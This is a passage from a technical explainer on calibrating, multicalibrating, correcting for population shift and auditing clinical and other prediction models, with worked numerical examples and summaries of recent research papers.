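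Tax and colleagues say their results contradict the finding that isotonic regression is often good enough. The amount of data may explain much of the disagreement. MCGrad cut the error by 93% on a public dataset with 3.2 million cases, but by only 4% on one with 30,000 and 3% on one with 11,000. Hansen and colleagues also found that multicalibration works best when data is plentiful. A provider with a few thousand patients should probably use its data for training and ordinary recalibration, then check the groups its buyers care about. One with millions of cases has good reason to try multicalibration. Neither study measured the losses from actual decisions, so a buyer cannot tell how much multicalibration would reduce its own losses.

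### What the promise depends on

An omnipredictor is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best rule in its comparison class, C. If C contains only "treat everyone" and "treat no one", any calibrated model qualifies, including the one that left Hospital A losing 790. A buyer should ask whether C includes the rule it uses now and the best simple alternatives it knows of. Even if C does, a specialist who uses information the provider never collected may do better than every rule in C.

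The buyer's loss also has to be in L. Multicalibration can cover some losses that depend on the patient, such as when a biopsy is riskier for people who take blood thinners. The provider multicalibrates for each comparison rule restricted to those patients, and for each rule restricted to everyone else. *Omnipredictors* proves that the clinic can then use a different loss for each group and still match the best comparison rule in each.

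Omniprediction, like calibration, holds only for the population that supplied the data. It also assumes that acting on the predictions does not change how the outcomes depend on the inputs. Multicalibration gives some protection against covariate shift, but not against concept shift. Tax and colleagues warn that after concept shift, MCGrad's corrections could make the predictions worse than the original model's.

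## Correcting for a different population

When a hospital's patients differ from the provider's, the provider can sometimes correct for the difference without outcomes from the hospital. This requires the hospital's inputs, such as ages and test results, and an assumption about what is the same in both populations.

### Weighting the provider's records

Under covariate shift, only the mix of patients differs, so the provider can reuse its own records, counting each one more or less heavily to reproduce the hospital's mix. Let p_S(x) and p_T(x) be the shares of source and target cases with inputs x, and let L(x) be the average decision loss for those cases, which is the same in both populations. Then:

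E_T[ℓ] = Σ p_T(x) L(x) = Σ p_S(x) × [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] × L(x) = E_S[w(x) ℓ]

The ratio w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x) is called the *importance weight* or density ratio.

Suppose a model's predictions lead to an average loss of 0.4 for scheduled patients and 1.5 for emergency patients. The provider's patients are mostly scheduled, and the hospital's are mostly emergencies.

| | Scheduled | Emergency | Average loss |
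|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per patient | 0.4 | 1.5 | |
| Share of source | 80% | 20% | 0.62 |
| Share of target | 30% | 70% | 1.17 |
| Weight | 0.375 | 3.5 | |

The hospital should expect a loss of 1.17 per patient, nearly twice the provider's figure. This estimate is less precise than the original because it depends mostly on the provider's few emergency patients. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw². For 1,000 source records, it is 1,000²/(800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390, so those records give about as precise an estimate as 390 records from the hospital would.

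The estimate also depends on the assumption of covariate shift. If the hospital's emergency patients arrive later in their illness and the inputs do not record this, their average loss might be 2.5, and the hospital's true loss would then be 1.87 per patient. The estimate would still be 1.17, because the provider calculates the weights from the inputs alone.

With many inputs, few patients match exactly, so the provider cannot find the weights by counting. Instead, it can pool the two sets of records and train a classifier to predict which population each one came from. If s(x) is the predicted probability that a record came from the target, and n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target records, then:

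w(x) = [s(x)/(1 − s(x))] × (n_S/n_T)

With 1,000 records from each population, the pool has 1,100 scheduled patients, 300 from the target population and 800 from the other. The odds that a scheduled patient came from the target are therefore 300 to 800, which gives the weight of 0.375. The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate for this to work, even if the provider never uses them to label a record.

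The provider can also use weights to correct the predictions themselves. In the two-hospital example, the model gave 600 low-scoring patients a 5% risk when 15% of them had the disease. Suppose 500 of the provider's own 600 low-scoring patients were under 50 and had no risk, and the other 100 were older and had a 30% risk. The model's 5% was then correct for the provider's patients. At the hospitals, half of the low-scoring patients are under 50. To match that, the provider can give its younger low-scoring patients a weight of 0.6 and the older ones a weight of 3, then recalibrate. The new prediction is (100 × 3 × 0.30)/600 = 15%, which is correct for the hospitals, although they supplied no outcomes.

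A mistake in the weights leads to a mistake in the estimate. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (2023) reduces this danger by combining weights with a regression. Applied to a decision loss, the method would start with a regression m(x) that predicts the loss from the inputs. The estimate is then:

E_T[m(x)] + E_S[w(x) × (ℓ − m(x))]

Suppose the regression predicts a loss of 1.2 for emergency patients instead of 1.5. The first term is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.96. The second term adds 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.3 = 0.21, which brings the total back to 1.17. The estimate is right on average if either the regression or the weights are right.

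### Adjusting for a different base rate

Label shift, such as a lung infection becoming rarer, needs a different correction. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is ill equal the odds in the population multiplied by a factor that depends on the patient's X-ray. Label shift leaves that factor unchanged, so the provider only has to replace the old population odds with the new ones. If π_S and π_T are the source and target base rates:

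new odds = old odds × [π_T/(1 − π_T)] / [π_S/(1 − π_S)]

A model calibrated for a population where 10% are ill might give a hospital patient a 30% probability of illness. If only 2% are ill at the hospital, the patient's odds of illness fall from 0.429 to 0.079, and the corrected prediction is about 7%. With a treatment threshold of 10%, the hospital would treat this patient on the original prediction but not on the corrected one.

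The hospital may not know its own base rate. Moreo describes a simple way to estimate it without any outcomes, called *adjusted classify and count*. Under label shift, the model flags the same fraction of ill patients as it did at the source, and the same fraction of healthy ones. If these fractions are TPR and FPR, and the model flags a fraction f of the hospital's patients, then:

π_T = (f − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

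Suppose the model flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and at the hospital it flags 11.4% of all patients. The estimated base rate of illness is (0.114 − 0.10)/0.70, or 2%. Most of the flagged patients are healthy, so counting them all as ill would give a rate almost six times the estimate.

When the outcome is rare, a small error in the measured false-positive rate can greatly change the estimated base rate. If the true false-positive rate is 11% but the provider measured it as 10%, the model will flag 12.4% of the hospital's patients and the formula will give a base rate of 3.4%. The corrected prediction is then 12%, which puts the patient back above the hospital's threshold.

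Another method, from 2002, starts with the source base rate and uses it to correct every prediction. The provider then takes the average of the corrected predictions as the new base rate and repeats these steps until the estimate stabilizes. Moreo reports that this works extremely well, although it depends on the model having been calibrated at the source.

The provider has to decide which kind of shift it is facing, because the two corrections give different results. A correct prediction of 30% should stay at 30% under pure covariate shift but fall to 7% under label shift. The provider often can't tell which shift has occurred from a change in the inputs alone, so it helps to ask what causes what. A disease changes an X-ray, which suggests label shift, whereas age and smoking help to cause a disease, which suggests covariate shift. Even specialists disagree about particular cases. Moreo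 argues that the problem addressed by one calibration method was described as covariate shift when only the proportions of the categories had changed, which would make it label shift.

### One predictor for many populations

Weighting requires a separate calculation for each target, so a provider with 50 clinics would need inputs from all of them and would have to repeat the work whenever a clinic's patients changed. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) show in *Universal adaptability* that a provider can do the work in advance, using only its own data. Each clinic then estimates how common the outcome is among its patients by averaging the predictions over them. They call a predictor *universally adaptable* if, for any target, this estimate is about as accurate as one from weighting the source outcomes.

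The provider achieves this by making the predictor multiaccurate for a class W of possible weights, which means that |E_S[w(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ α for every w in W. Kim and colleagues call this multicalibration, but their theorem needs only this weaker condition. Let w* be the true weight for some target. Under covariate shift, the theorem states that for every w in W:

|E_T[p(x)] − E_T[y]| ≤ |E_S[w(x)y] − E_T[y]| + α + E_S|w(x) − w*(x)|

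The left side is the error from averaging the predictions. The first term on the right is the error from weighting the source outcomes by w, and the last term is the average distance between w and the true weight. If W contains the true weight, only α remains.

The proof starts with the average prediction in the target, which equals E_S[w*(x)p(x)]. Predictions lie between 0 and 1, so replacing w* with w changes this by at most the average distance between w and w*. Replacing p(x) with y then changes it by at most α, because the predictor is multiaccurate. The result is the weighted average of the source outcomes.

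In the two-hospital example, a model that predicts 30% for patients aged 50 or older and 0% for younger patients is multiaccurate for every possible change in the age mix. A clinic where 90% of patients are 50 or older would get an average prediction of 27%, which is correct if age is the only relevant difference.

A decision-maker needs more than the right average, because its loss depends on which patients it treats. Suppose it follows a rule δ that uses only the prediction, and let Δℓ be how much the outcome changes the loss from the chosen action. The difference between its actual and estimated loss in the target is:

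E_S[w*(x) × Δℓ(δ(p(x))) × (y − p(x))]

Multicalibration for w* makes this zero because the weighted errors cancel at each value of the prediction, which multiaccuracy for w* does not ensure. With multicalibration, both guarantees, no regret and accurate loss estimation, carry over to the target for every table of losses. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) adds that when the class of functions is rich enough, a multicalibrated predictor also has close to the lowest possible squared error in each target.

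Kim and colleagues tested their method on two US health surveys linked to death records. The source was a survey of 20,050 adults that included unusually many older, Black and Hispanic people, and the target was a more representative survey with 19,738 records. They estimated the share of people who died within 15 years, which was 27.7% in the source and 17.6% in the target. They started with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and corrected it for multiaccuracy using only source data. The table shows the size of each method's error in percentage points.

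| Group | True rate in target | Source average | Weighting | Weighting within the group | Random forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.6% | 10.1 | 2.4 | | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| White | 18.7% | 18.6 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Black | 18.9% | 4.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hispanic | 10.2% | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Aged 18–24 | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
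| Aged 75 or over | 86.3% | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The corrected forest did better overall than weighting, although the researchers had fitted the weights to this particular target. But its error was almost as large as the true death rate for adults under 25, and the correction made the forest worse for people aged 75 or over. A clinic that treats mainly one kind of patient should therefore ask for the error in that group.

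A second experiment used 31,319 online interviews to estimate how many people had voted in the 2014 US midterm election. Raising each person's odds of belonging to the target population to successively higher powers made the target more extreme, so that odds of 3 became 9 and then 27. Weighting stayed nearly unbiased, but its estimates varied widely from sample to sample. A forest corrected with ridge regression, a form of linear regression, had low error and varied less. A forest corrected with decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift, but had considerable error when a logistic model had generated it.

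The provider therefore has to anticipate the kinds of shift its buyers will face. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove a more general bound in which the error grows with the distance between the true weight and the nearest function that the correction process can build. Adding together many small trees lets the process build many more functions than it could with single trees. But Ye and Li find that correcting for more groups and finer ranges of predictions can slightly increase the squared error, so the provider should use held-out data to decide when to stop.

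### Treatment effects and quantities

A clinic may need to predict how much a treatment would help each patient, as well as how ill the patient is likely to become. *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024) extends universal adaptability to this case. The provider trains one model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, makes both multiaccurate, and estimates the treatment effect as the difference between their predictions. If the weights for a target population are in the declared class, the average error in the estimated effect is at most 2α. The same bound applies to the average error in each declared subgroup, multiplied by the subgroup's share of the target population. The weights must also account for differences between treated and untreated patients.

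In simulations, the correction consistently improved this simple method when the shift was moderate or strong. With little training data, the corrected method also beat causal forests, a more specialised technique. The corrected method's advantage over more advanced methods shrank as the data grew. Kern and colleagues also applied the correction to the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone replacement therapy in a large observational study and a clinical trial. They trained models of the therapy's effect on blood pressure on the observational data, then corrected them with a sample from the trial, and even a small sample reduced the bias. Training on a small trial sample alone gave a good estimate of the average effect but poor estimates of how it varied between patients.

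*HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) replaces the error y − p(x) with other measures of how wrong a prediction is. This lets a provider prepare quantile predictions and uncertainty intervals for unknown target populations. For example, a chain of shops could ask for a stock level that will exceed demand 75% of the time, even in a town whose mix of customers differs from the provider's.

### Training for the worst case

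*Distributionally robust optimisation* protects against a set of possible populations by training for the worst of them. If U is the set, the provider looks for the predictor f that minimises the highest loss in U:

min over f of max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(f)]

U might contain several known hospitals, or every reweighting of the source data up to some limit. Unlike multicalibration for weights on the inputs, this approach can cover concept shift if U contains populations in which the same inputs lead to different outcomes.

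This protection can make predictions much less accurate for most patients. Suppose that among patients with the same recorded inputs, 10% are ill in most regions and 40% are ill in a few. The model's inputs do not include the patient's region, and 90% of the source patients come from the low-risk regions. Ordinary training with squared error gives a prediction of 13%, the average risk. Worst-case training over the two kinds of region gives a prediction of 40% for all of these patients, because the squared error is higher in the high-risk regions and predicting 40% minimizes it there.

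| | Predict 13% | Predict 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in source population | 0.113 | 0.186 |
| Squared error in high-risk regions | 0.313 | 0.240 |
| Decision loss in source population | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Decision loss in high-risk regions | 1.60 | 0.60 |

The decision losses are for a hospital that assigns a loss of 4 to a missed case and 1 to a needless treatment, so its treatment threshold is 20%. With the worst-case model, it treats everyone. This raises its loss by 0.35 per patient if its patients resemble the source population and lowers it by 1.00 per patient if they come from a high-risk region. The worst-case model is therefore worth using if the hospital believes the chance of a high-risk population is above about 26%. A different set U would give different numbers.

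A buyer in the source population also can no longer trust the worst-case prediction of 40% as a probability. Kern and colleagues point out that worst-case training can change which predictor is best, even with unlimited data. A multiaccuracy correction instead moves the predictor towards the true probabilities, so Kern and colleagues expect it to be less conservative than worst-case training when the population has not changed.

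Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to concept shift by allowing the weights to depend on the outcome as well as the inputs. If the predictor is multicalibrated for the ratio p_T(x, y)/p_S(x, y) of every target T in a set, adjusting its predictions cannot reduce the squared error in any of those targets by more than 2√α, so the predictor is approximately calibrated in all of them. To meet this condition, the provider may have to stop using information whose meaning varies between populations, which can make the predictions less accurate in the source population. The provider may also find that no useful predictor meets the condition. In the example above, no single prediction can be right both where the risk is 10% and where it is 40%.

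The experiments compared this method with ordinary and worst-case training on three tasks: predicting incomes in occupations absent from the training data, estimating poverty from satellite images of new countries, and predicting a ship's power use under different conditions. Each method's settings were chosen using data from the source populations, as a real provider would have to do.

| | Income error | Poverty correlation (higher is better) | Ship power error |
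|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.487 | 0.48 | 1.92 |
| Worst-case training | 0.481 | 0.38 | 1.69 |
| Extended multicalibration | 0.428 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| Ordinary training on target data | 0.332 | 0.71 | 1.18 |

Extended multicalibration clearly helped on the income task, but its lead on the other two tasks was within the variation between runs. Worst-case training did worse than ordinary training on the poverty task, even though each method was scored on whichever area, urban or rural, it handled worse. No method performed nearly as well as training on data from the target, so a buyer that can collect its own outcome data has good reason to do so.

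### Populations that barely overlap

Weighting cannot help with patients who are missing from the source data. If the provider's data include no emergency patients, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero, and any prediction about them is a guess.

Having only a few emergency patients is not much better. Suppose they make up 1% of the provider's 1,000 patients, compared with 70% of the hospital's. Each of the 10 emergency patients gets a weight of 70, and the effective sample size is about 20. Analysts often cap large weights to stabilize the estimates. With a cap of 5, emergency patients would make up 14% of the weighted data instead of 70%, and the estimated loss would be 0.56 instead of 1.17. Kim and colleagues found the same trade-off in their voting experiment, where trimming the weights made the estimates much less variable but increased the error under extreme shifts.

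Universal adaptability does not avoid this problem. The theorem still holds for a weight of 70, but the provider would have only 10 emergency patients to confirm that its predictions are right for that group.

Two populations can also fail to overlap for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If the target hospital's scanner produces slightly brighter images than those in the source data, a classifier may be able to tell every source image from every target image. The weights then become useless, even though the disease looks the same to a doctor. The provider can leave brightness out of the weighting, but only if it is confident that brightness does not affect the model's errors.

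Weighting the training data can also have little effect on a large neural network. A network that can fit every training case exactly has almost no training loss under any set of weights, so the weights barely influence which network has the lowest loss. The weights matter more if the provider stops training early or limits the size of the network's parameters. Weighted evaluation and recalibration do not have this problem, because neither an average nor a two-parameter curve can fit every case.

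### When a broken data join looks like a new population

Weights can be misleading when a fault in the data system changes the inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts which subscribers to a music-streaming service will fail to renew. The service learns the outcomes only weeks later, so until then it has to estimate how well the model is working.

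They made two changes that made subscribers look less active. In the first, they increased the share of subscribers who actually used the service less. In the second, they set the activity figures to zero for a random half of the subscribers, to imitate a failed join, in which the system cannot match some subscribers to their listening records and fills in zeros. They then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged subscribers who leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags. The table shows the average error over 30 random draws.

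| What changed | Assuming no change | Weighting | Assuming only the records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Weighting was almost exactly right when behaviour changed, but it did worse than no correction when the join failed. In the older data, subscribers with no recorded activity really were inactive and quite likely to leave, and weighting gave them more importance. But many of the subscribers with zeros after the failed join were still listening to music and had no more reason to leave than before. The failure had changed the relationship between recorded activity and leaving, even though true activity was related to leaving as before. Because the model uses only the records, this was concept shift.

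The method in the last column matches new records to old ones, assuming that the outcomes have stayed the same. It worked well for the failed join and very badly for the change in behaviour. The service could not have known which method to use by looking only at the activity figures.

Leest and colleagues use the data system's logs. If the logs show that a join failed for half of the subscribers, the service can erase the same fields from half of its older, labelled records. It then weights those records using only inputs that the fault did not affect, runs the model on them and measures its performance. They tested this with simulated faults on 12 benchmark datasets and on data about subscriptions, taxi trips and loans. Their method usually gave the most accurate estimates. When fields were missing from the subscription data, its estimates of the F1 score were off by 0.07 on average, compared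 with 0.10 for weighting and 0.11 for assuming no change. For loans, assuming no change was sometimes more accurate.

The main experiments assumed that the service had already identified every fault. When some faults went unnoticed, the estimates were less accurate, though still generally better than ordinary weighting once the service had found at least one. A hospital that wants to correct for a different population should therefore first check that both sites record the inputs the same way, including their units and how they fill in missing values.

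Even with good logs, the method can miss a sudden decline. In a 12-week simulation of the subscription service, the model's performance fell sharply in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving was nearly double that of the week before. The estimate missed the fall, which would have happened even without the simulated faults. The researchers did not establish the cause. The service would have discovered it only when the outcomes arrived, 37 days after the predictions.

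## Auditing the model on local outcomes

A hospital that can wait for its own outcomes can have the model score its patients, find out what happened to them, and calculate the loss it would have incurred by following the predictions. This doesn't require any assumptions about how its patients differ from the provider's.

### The procedure

1. Fix the rule in advance, such as treating every patient with a predicted risk of at least 10%, along with the outcome and the population.
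2. Run the model silently, so that it scores patients as it would in normal use but no clinician sees the scores.
3. Collect the outcome for every scored patient, including those the rule would have left untreated.
4. Calculate the rule's average decision loss. Compare it with the loss that the predictions implied, and with the losses from acting on everyone and on no one.
5. Repeat the comparison for each group that matters.
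6. If the rule does badly, recalibrate the model or move the cutoff, and test the new version on fresh patients.

Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals around Boston, ran Epic's sepsis model silently for eleven weeks in 2024. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) audits the model using the scores from 31,951 hospital visits. The silence matters because a visible alert changes treatment and therefore outcomes. If an alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the audit will count a useful alert as a false alarm.

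Hospital A, which assigns a loss of 9 to a missed case and 1 to a needless treatment, could expect these results from its faulty model:

| | Average loss per patient |
|---|---|
| Planned rule, according to the predictions | 0.55 |
| Planned rule, actual | 1.09 |
| Treating everyone | 0.79 |
| Treating no one | 1.89 |

With 1,000 patients, the 95% margin of error on the 1.09 is about 0.16, so the gap between it and the 0.55 is too large to be due to chance. To compare the rule with treating everyone, the hospital should calculate the difference for each patient and then average, because both figures come from the same patients. The average difference is 0.30, with a margin of 0.17, so the hospital would do better to treat everyone than to follow the model.

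The hospital can next find the fault by comparing predictions with outcomes in each range of scores. Here, patients with a predicted risk of 5% actually have a risk of 15%. Recalibration, for instance by isotonic regression, would correct both the decision and the estimated loss. Lowering the cutoff to 5% would lead to the same treatment, but the estimated loss would still be wrong, at 0.85 instead of the actual 0.79.

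The hospital needs new patients for the second test because it chose the repair that looked best on the first group, and part of that result was luck. If 20 unrelated rules all had a true loss of 1.09, the best of them would appear to have a loss of about 0.94 in a sample of 1,000. Different cutoffs on one score are similar rules, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes the chosen cutoff look better than it is.

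### How many patients to include

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that works whatever the pattern of losses, as long as the patients are independent. If losses lie between 0 and B, the average loss in the sample will be within t of the true average, with probability 1 − δ, when:

n ≥ B² ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For Hospital A, B is 9. A margin of 0.2 at 95% confidence takes 81 × 3.69/0.08, or about 3,700 patients.

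This figure is cautious because it allows for the worst case, in which half of the patients have a loss of 9 and the rest have none. Suppose instead that nearly all the loss comes from missing 3% of patients. The average loss is then 0.27 and its standard deviation is 9 × √(0.03 × 0.97), or 1.54. The usual normal approximation gives a sample size of only (1.96 × 1.54/0.2)², or about 230 patients.

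Those 230 patients would include only about seven misses, which is too few to trust the approximation. About 8% of the time, they would include three or fewer. With three misses, the hospital would estimate a loss of 0.12 with an upper limit of 0.25, which is below the true loss. A 95% interval should fall entirely below the true loss only 2.5% of the time.

A reasonable compromise is to count the misses and use an exact binomial interval. If the hospital found 12 misses among 400 patients, the interval for the miss rate would be about 1.6% to 5.2%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.14 to 0.47. All these calculations treat cases as independent, but repeat visits by one patient add less information than visits by different patients.

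A hospital may also want to check the probabilities themselves. An old rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the number from the expected frequency of the outcome and the expected spread of predictions. They set a target precision for each of several measures, including the ratio of observed to expected cases, the calibration slope, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and net benefit, then use the largest of the resulting sample sizes. The calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too moderate, often requires the largest sample.

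For the ratio of observed to expected cases, the formula is:

n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

Here φ is the frequency of the outcome and SE is the target standard error of the log of the ratio. If 3% of patients have the outcome and the hospital wants a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.25 around a ratio of 1, SE is 0.114. The hospital then needs about 2,500 patients, about 75 of whom will have the outcome.

### Choosing a cutoff with a guarantee

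A hospital can test several cutoffs on its audit data and still get a guarantee for the one it picks, if it accounts for having tested several.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) covers losses that can only fall as the cutoff comes down. The loss from missed cases is an example, because a lower cutoff never misses more patients. The hospital sets a limit α and picks the highest cutoff for which:

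(total loss in the sample + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B allows for the possibility that the next patient will be a missed case. With 500 patients and a limit of 0.3, Hospital A could accept a cutoff that missed up to 15 cases, compared with 16 without the extra term. The guarantee holds on average over many repetitions of the whole process, so a particular cutoff may still miss more cases than the limit allows.

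Lowering the cutoff can raise or lower total decision loss, because it also adds needless treatments. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) therefore tests, for each candidate cutoff, the hypothesis that its loss is above the limit. The hospital keeps only the cutoffs for which it can reject that hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests. With 95% confidence, all the cutoffs it keeps meet the limit, so it can choose any of them.

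Correcting for multiple candidates makes the test stricter. With 3,700 patients and ten candidate cutoffs, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality would pass a cutoff only if its observed loss was at least 0.24 below Hospital A's limit. For a single candidate, a margin of 0.18 would be enough. The hospital can use the 0.18 margin for all ten if it tests them in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first failure. Both methods assume that future patients will resemble those in the audit.

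### Calibration decision loss

A hospital that knows its own loss function should measure the model's loss directly. A provider with many buyers, or a hospital whose loss function may change, would prefer one figure that covers every loss function.

The usual choice is the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between a prediction and the actual frequency of the outcome among cases with that prediction. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, propose a measure based on decisions instead. *Calibration decision loss* is the most that any decision-maker could gain by replacing each prediction with the actual frequency before acting. To make the figure comparable across decisions, they consider only losses between 0 and 1. In symbols, with σ standing for any rule that turns predictions into actions:

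CDL = max over ℓ and σ of E[ℓ(a(p), y)] − E[ℓ(σ(p), y)]

Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. The expected calibration error is 0.2, but someone who carries an umbrella when the chance is at least 50% loses nothing, because each forecast is on the correct side of the threshold. Someone with a threshold of 35% loses, because they carry an umbrella every day but should leave it at home on half of them. The calibration decision loss, which is the worst case over all decisions, is between 0.1 and 0.2.

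By the bound given earlier, calibration decision loss is at most twice the expected calibration error. Hu and Wu show that it is also at least the square of that error:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

Gopalan and Hu describe two predictors that lie near the ends of this wide range. One predicts 50% for everyone when the true frequency is 55%. Its expected calibration error is 0.05 and its calibration decision loss is 0.10. The other spreads its predictions evenly between 5% and 100%, and each is 5 points too high. Its expected calibration error is also 0.05, but its calibration decision loss is only about 0.0025, because a buyer with any given threshold misjudges only the few cases with predictions just above it and loses little on each.

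### Why these two measures cannot be audited

In general, neither measure can be estimated reliably from a finite sample, however large. The problem arises when a model gives almost every patient a different prediction, as most modern models do.

A model can be perfectly calibrated in one population and badly miscalibrated in another, yet the data from both can look the same if no prediction occurs twice in the sample. In the first population, for example, a patient with a prediction of 43.71% might have exactly that chance of being ill. In the second, every prediction might determine the outcome, so that patients at 43.71% are always ill and patients at 43.72% never are, in a pattern that looks random but matches the predictions on average.

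An auditor who wants a guarantee without assumptions has to allow for the second population, even though nobody expects a real disease to behave like it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states this limit precisely for the expected squared gap. If a model's predictions cover some range around a value c, then for any method of estimation there is a population where the estimate is wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2 on average, however many cases the auditor has. For c = 50% that is 0.125, which equals the squared gap when every prediction is off by about 35 percentage points.

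The result for calibration decision loss follows from the inequality above. If the expected calibration error is large, the calibration decision loss cannot be close to zero, so an auditor who could detect calibration decision loss could also detect a large expected calibration error.

Auditors commonly get around the problem by sorting predictions into bins, but the estimated error can then depend on the choice of bins. Gopalan and Hu consider a model that predicts just under 50% for cases that never have the outcome and just over 50% for an equal number that always do. The estimated error is nearly 0.5 with an even number of equal-width bins, but 0 with an odd number, because the middle bin then contains both groups.

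A model that uses only a few distinct predictions avoids this difficulty, because each prediction occurs many times. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proves that a recalibration method that guarantees a low expected calibration error in every population must usually produce predictions that stay constant over ranges of scores. Platt scaling cannot give this guarantee, because its output varies continuously.

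### Errors over intervals

An auditor can reliably measure the error over whole ranges of predictions. Rossellini and colleagues define the *cutoff calibration error* as:

max over intervals I of |E[(y − p) × 1{p is in I}]|

The error for each interval is the gap between the average outcome and the average prediction, multiplied by the interval's share of cases. In the two-hospital example, the worst interval contains the 600 patients at 5%, and its error is 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06.

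If a needless action has a loss of t and a missed case has a loss of 1 − t, a buyer could gain at most twice the cutoff calibration error from any *monotone* (non-decreasing) adjustment to the model's forecasts. Rossellini and colleagues consider monotone adjustments the right comparison for most purposes, because nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain was between 20% and 50%.

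This limit can be loose, like the earlier bound based on average calibration error. For Hospital A, whose losses are ten times those in the formula, the limit is 1.2 per patient. But the hospital can estimate its actual regret directly from the same data.

Under the paper's general bound, which is also conservative, an auditor would need about 200,000 patients to measure the cutoff calibration error to within 0.05 at 95% confidence. A hospital with fewer patients can test for miscalibration by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the model's predictions. It then checks whether the error on its real outcomes is larger than the simulated errors, which arise from chance alone.

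Gopalan and colleagues work out which other adjustments an auditor can allow for. The amount of data needed depends on how many patterns of decisions the adjusted predictions can produce at a fixed threshold. Monotone adjustments produce only simple cutoffs, so they need little data. Adjustments that lead a buyer to act on up to r separate ranges of scores need more, roughly in proportion to r. Smooth adjustments are impossible to audit. A smooth curve can still wiggle slightly above and below a threshold, and each crossing changes the decision, so smoothness does not limit the number of patterns.

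Two papers from 2026 look for measures that do not depend on monotone adjustments. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask the buyer to round each prediction before acting on it. Rounding puts many cases at the same prediction, which makes their actual frequency measurable. Their measure, the *soft-binned calibration decision loss*, sets the rounding grid automatically. If the measure equals α, the grid spacing is between α/2 and α, so predictions from a worse model are rounded more coarsely. If the buyer rounds to that grid and losses are between 0 and 1, no rule for swapping one action for another could improve the average result by more than 4α. The guarantee does not extend to much finer grids.

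Ignoring logarithmic factors, this measure's estimation error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 100 times as much data. The same reduction would take 1,000 times as much data for a binned expected calibration error with a similar guarantee. In experiments where the best adjustment was not monotone, the new measure tracked regret, but the cutoff calibration error no longer did.

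Chatterjee and Barber's method does not require rounding. They sort the cases by prediction, take the error y − p for each, multiply the errors of neighbouring cases and average the products. If the model is calibrated, the errors are independent noise, so the products average out to zero. If predictions in some range are too low, neighbouring errors there tend to both be positive, which raises the average. Apart from sampling noise, the average never exceeds the expected squared gap, and it comes close when the gap changes gradually with the prediction.

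They also give a test for perfect calibration that is valid for any sample size, but in a small audit it can miss serious faults. If the predictions in Hospital A's two groups varied slightly around 5% and 30%, the test would need about 8,500 patients for its expected result to be large enough to reveal the fault, whereas comparing the losses directly revealed it with 1,000.

### Checking groups without chasing noise

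A model can pass the audit overall but fail for some groups of patients. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found that Epic's sepsis model, at its suggested cutoff of 25, flagged 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but only 35% among those under 34. It also flagged 32% of the older patients who did not have sepsis, compared with 0.8% of the younger ones. The younger group had only 54 sepsis cases, so the model's true detection rate for them could be from about 23% to 49%.

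Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a way to compare groups of different sizes. They calculate the cutoff calibration error within each group, then divide it by the noise expected in that group if the model were perfectly calibrated:

noise = √(sum of p(1 − p)) / number of patients

The evidence of a fault is strongest where the ratio is worst. On average, chance alone produces a cutoff calibration error of up to about 1.6 times the noise. In a group of 100 patients with predictions of 10%, the noise is 3 percentage points, so an error of 5 points could easily be chance. In a group of 10,000, the noise is 0.3 points, so the same error would be overwhelming evidence of a fault. Among Hospital A's 1,000 patients, the noise is about 1.1 points and the error is 6.

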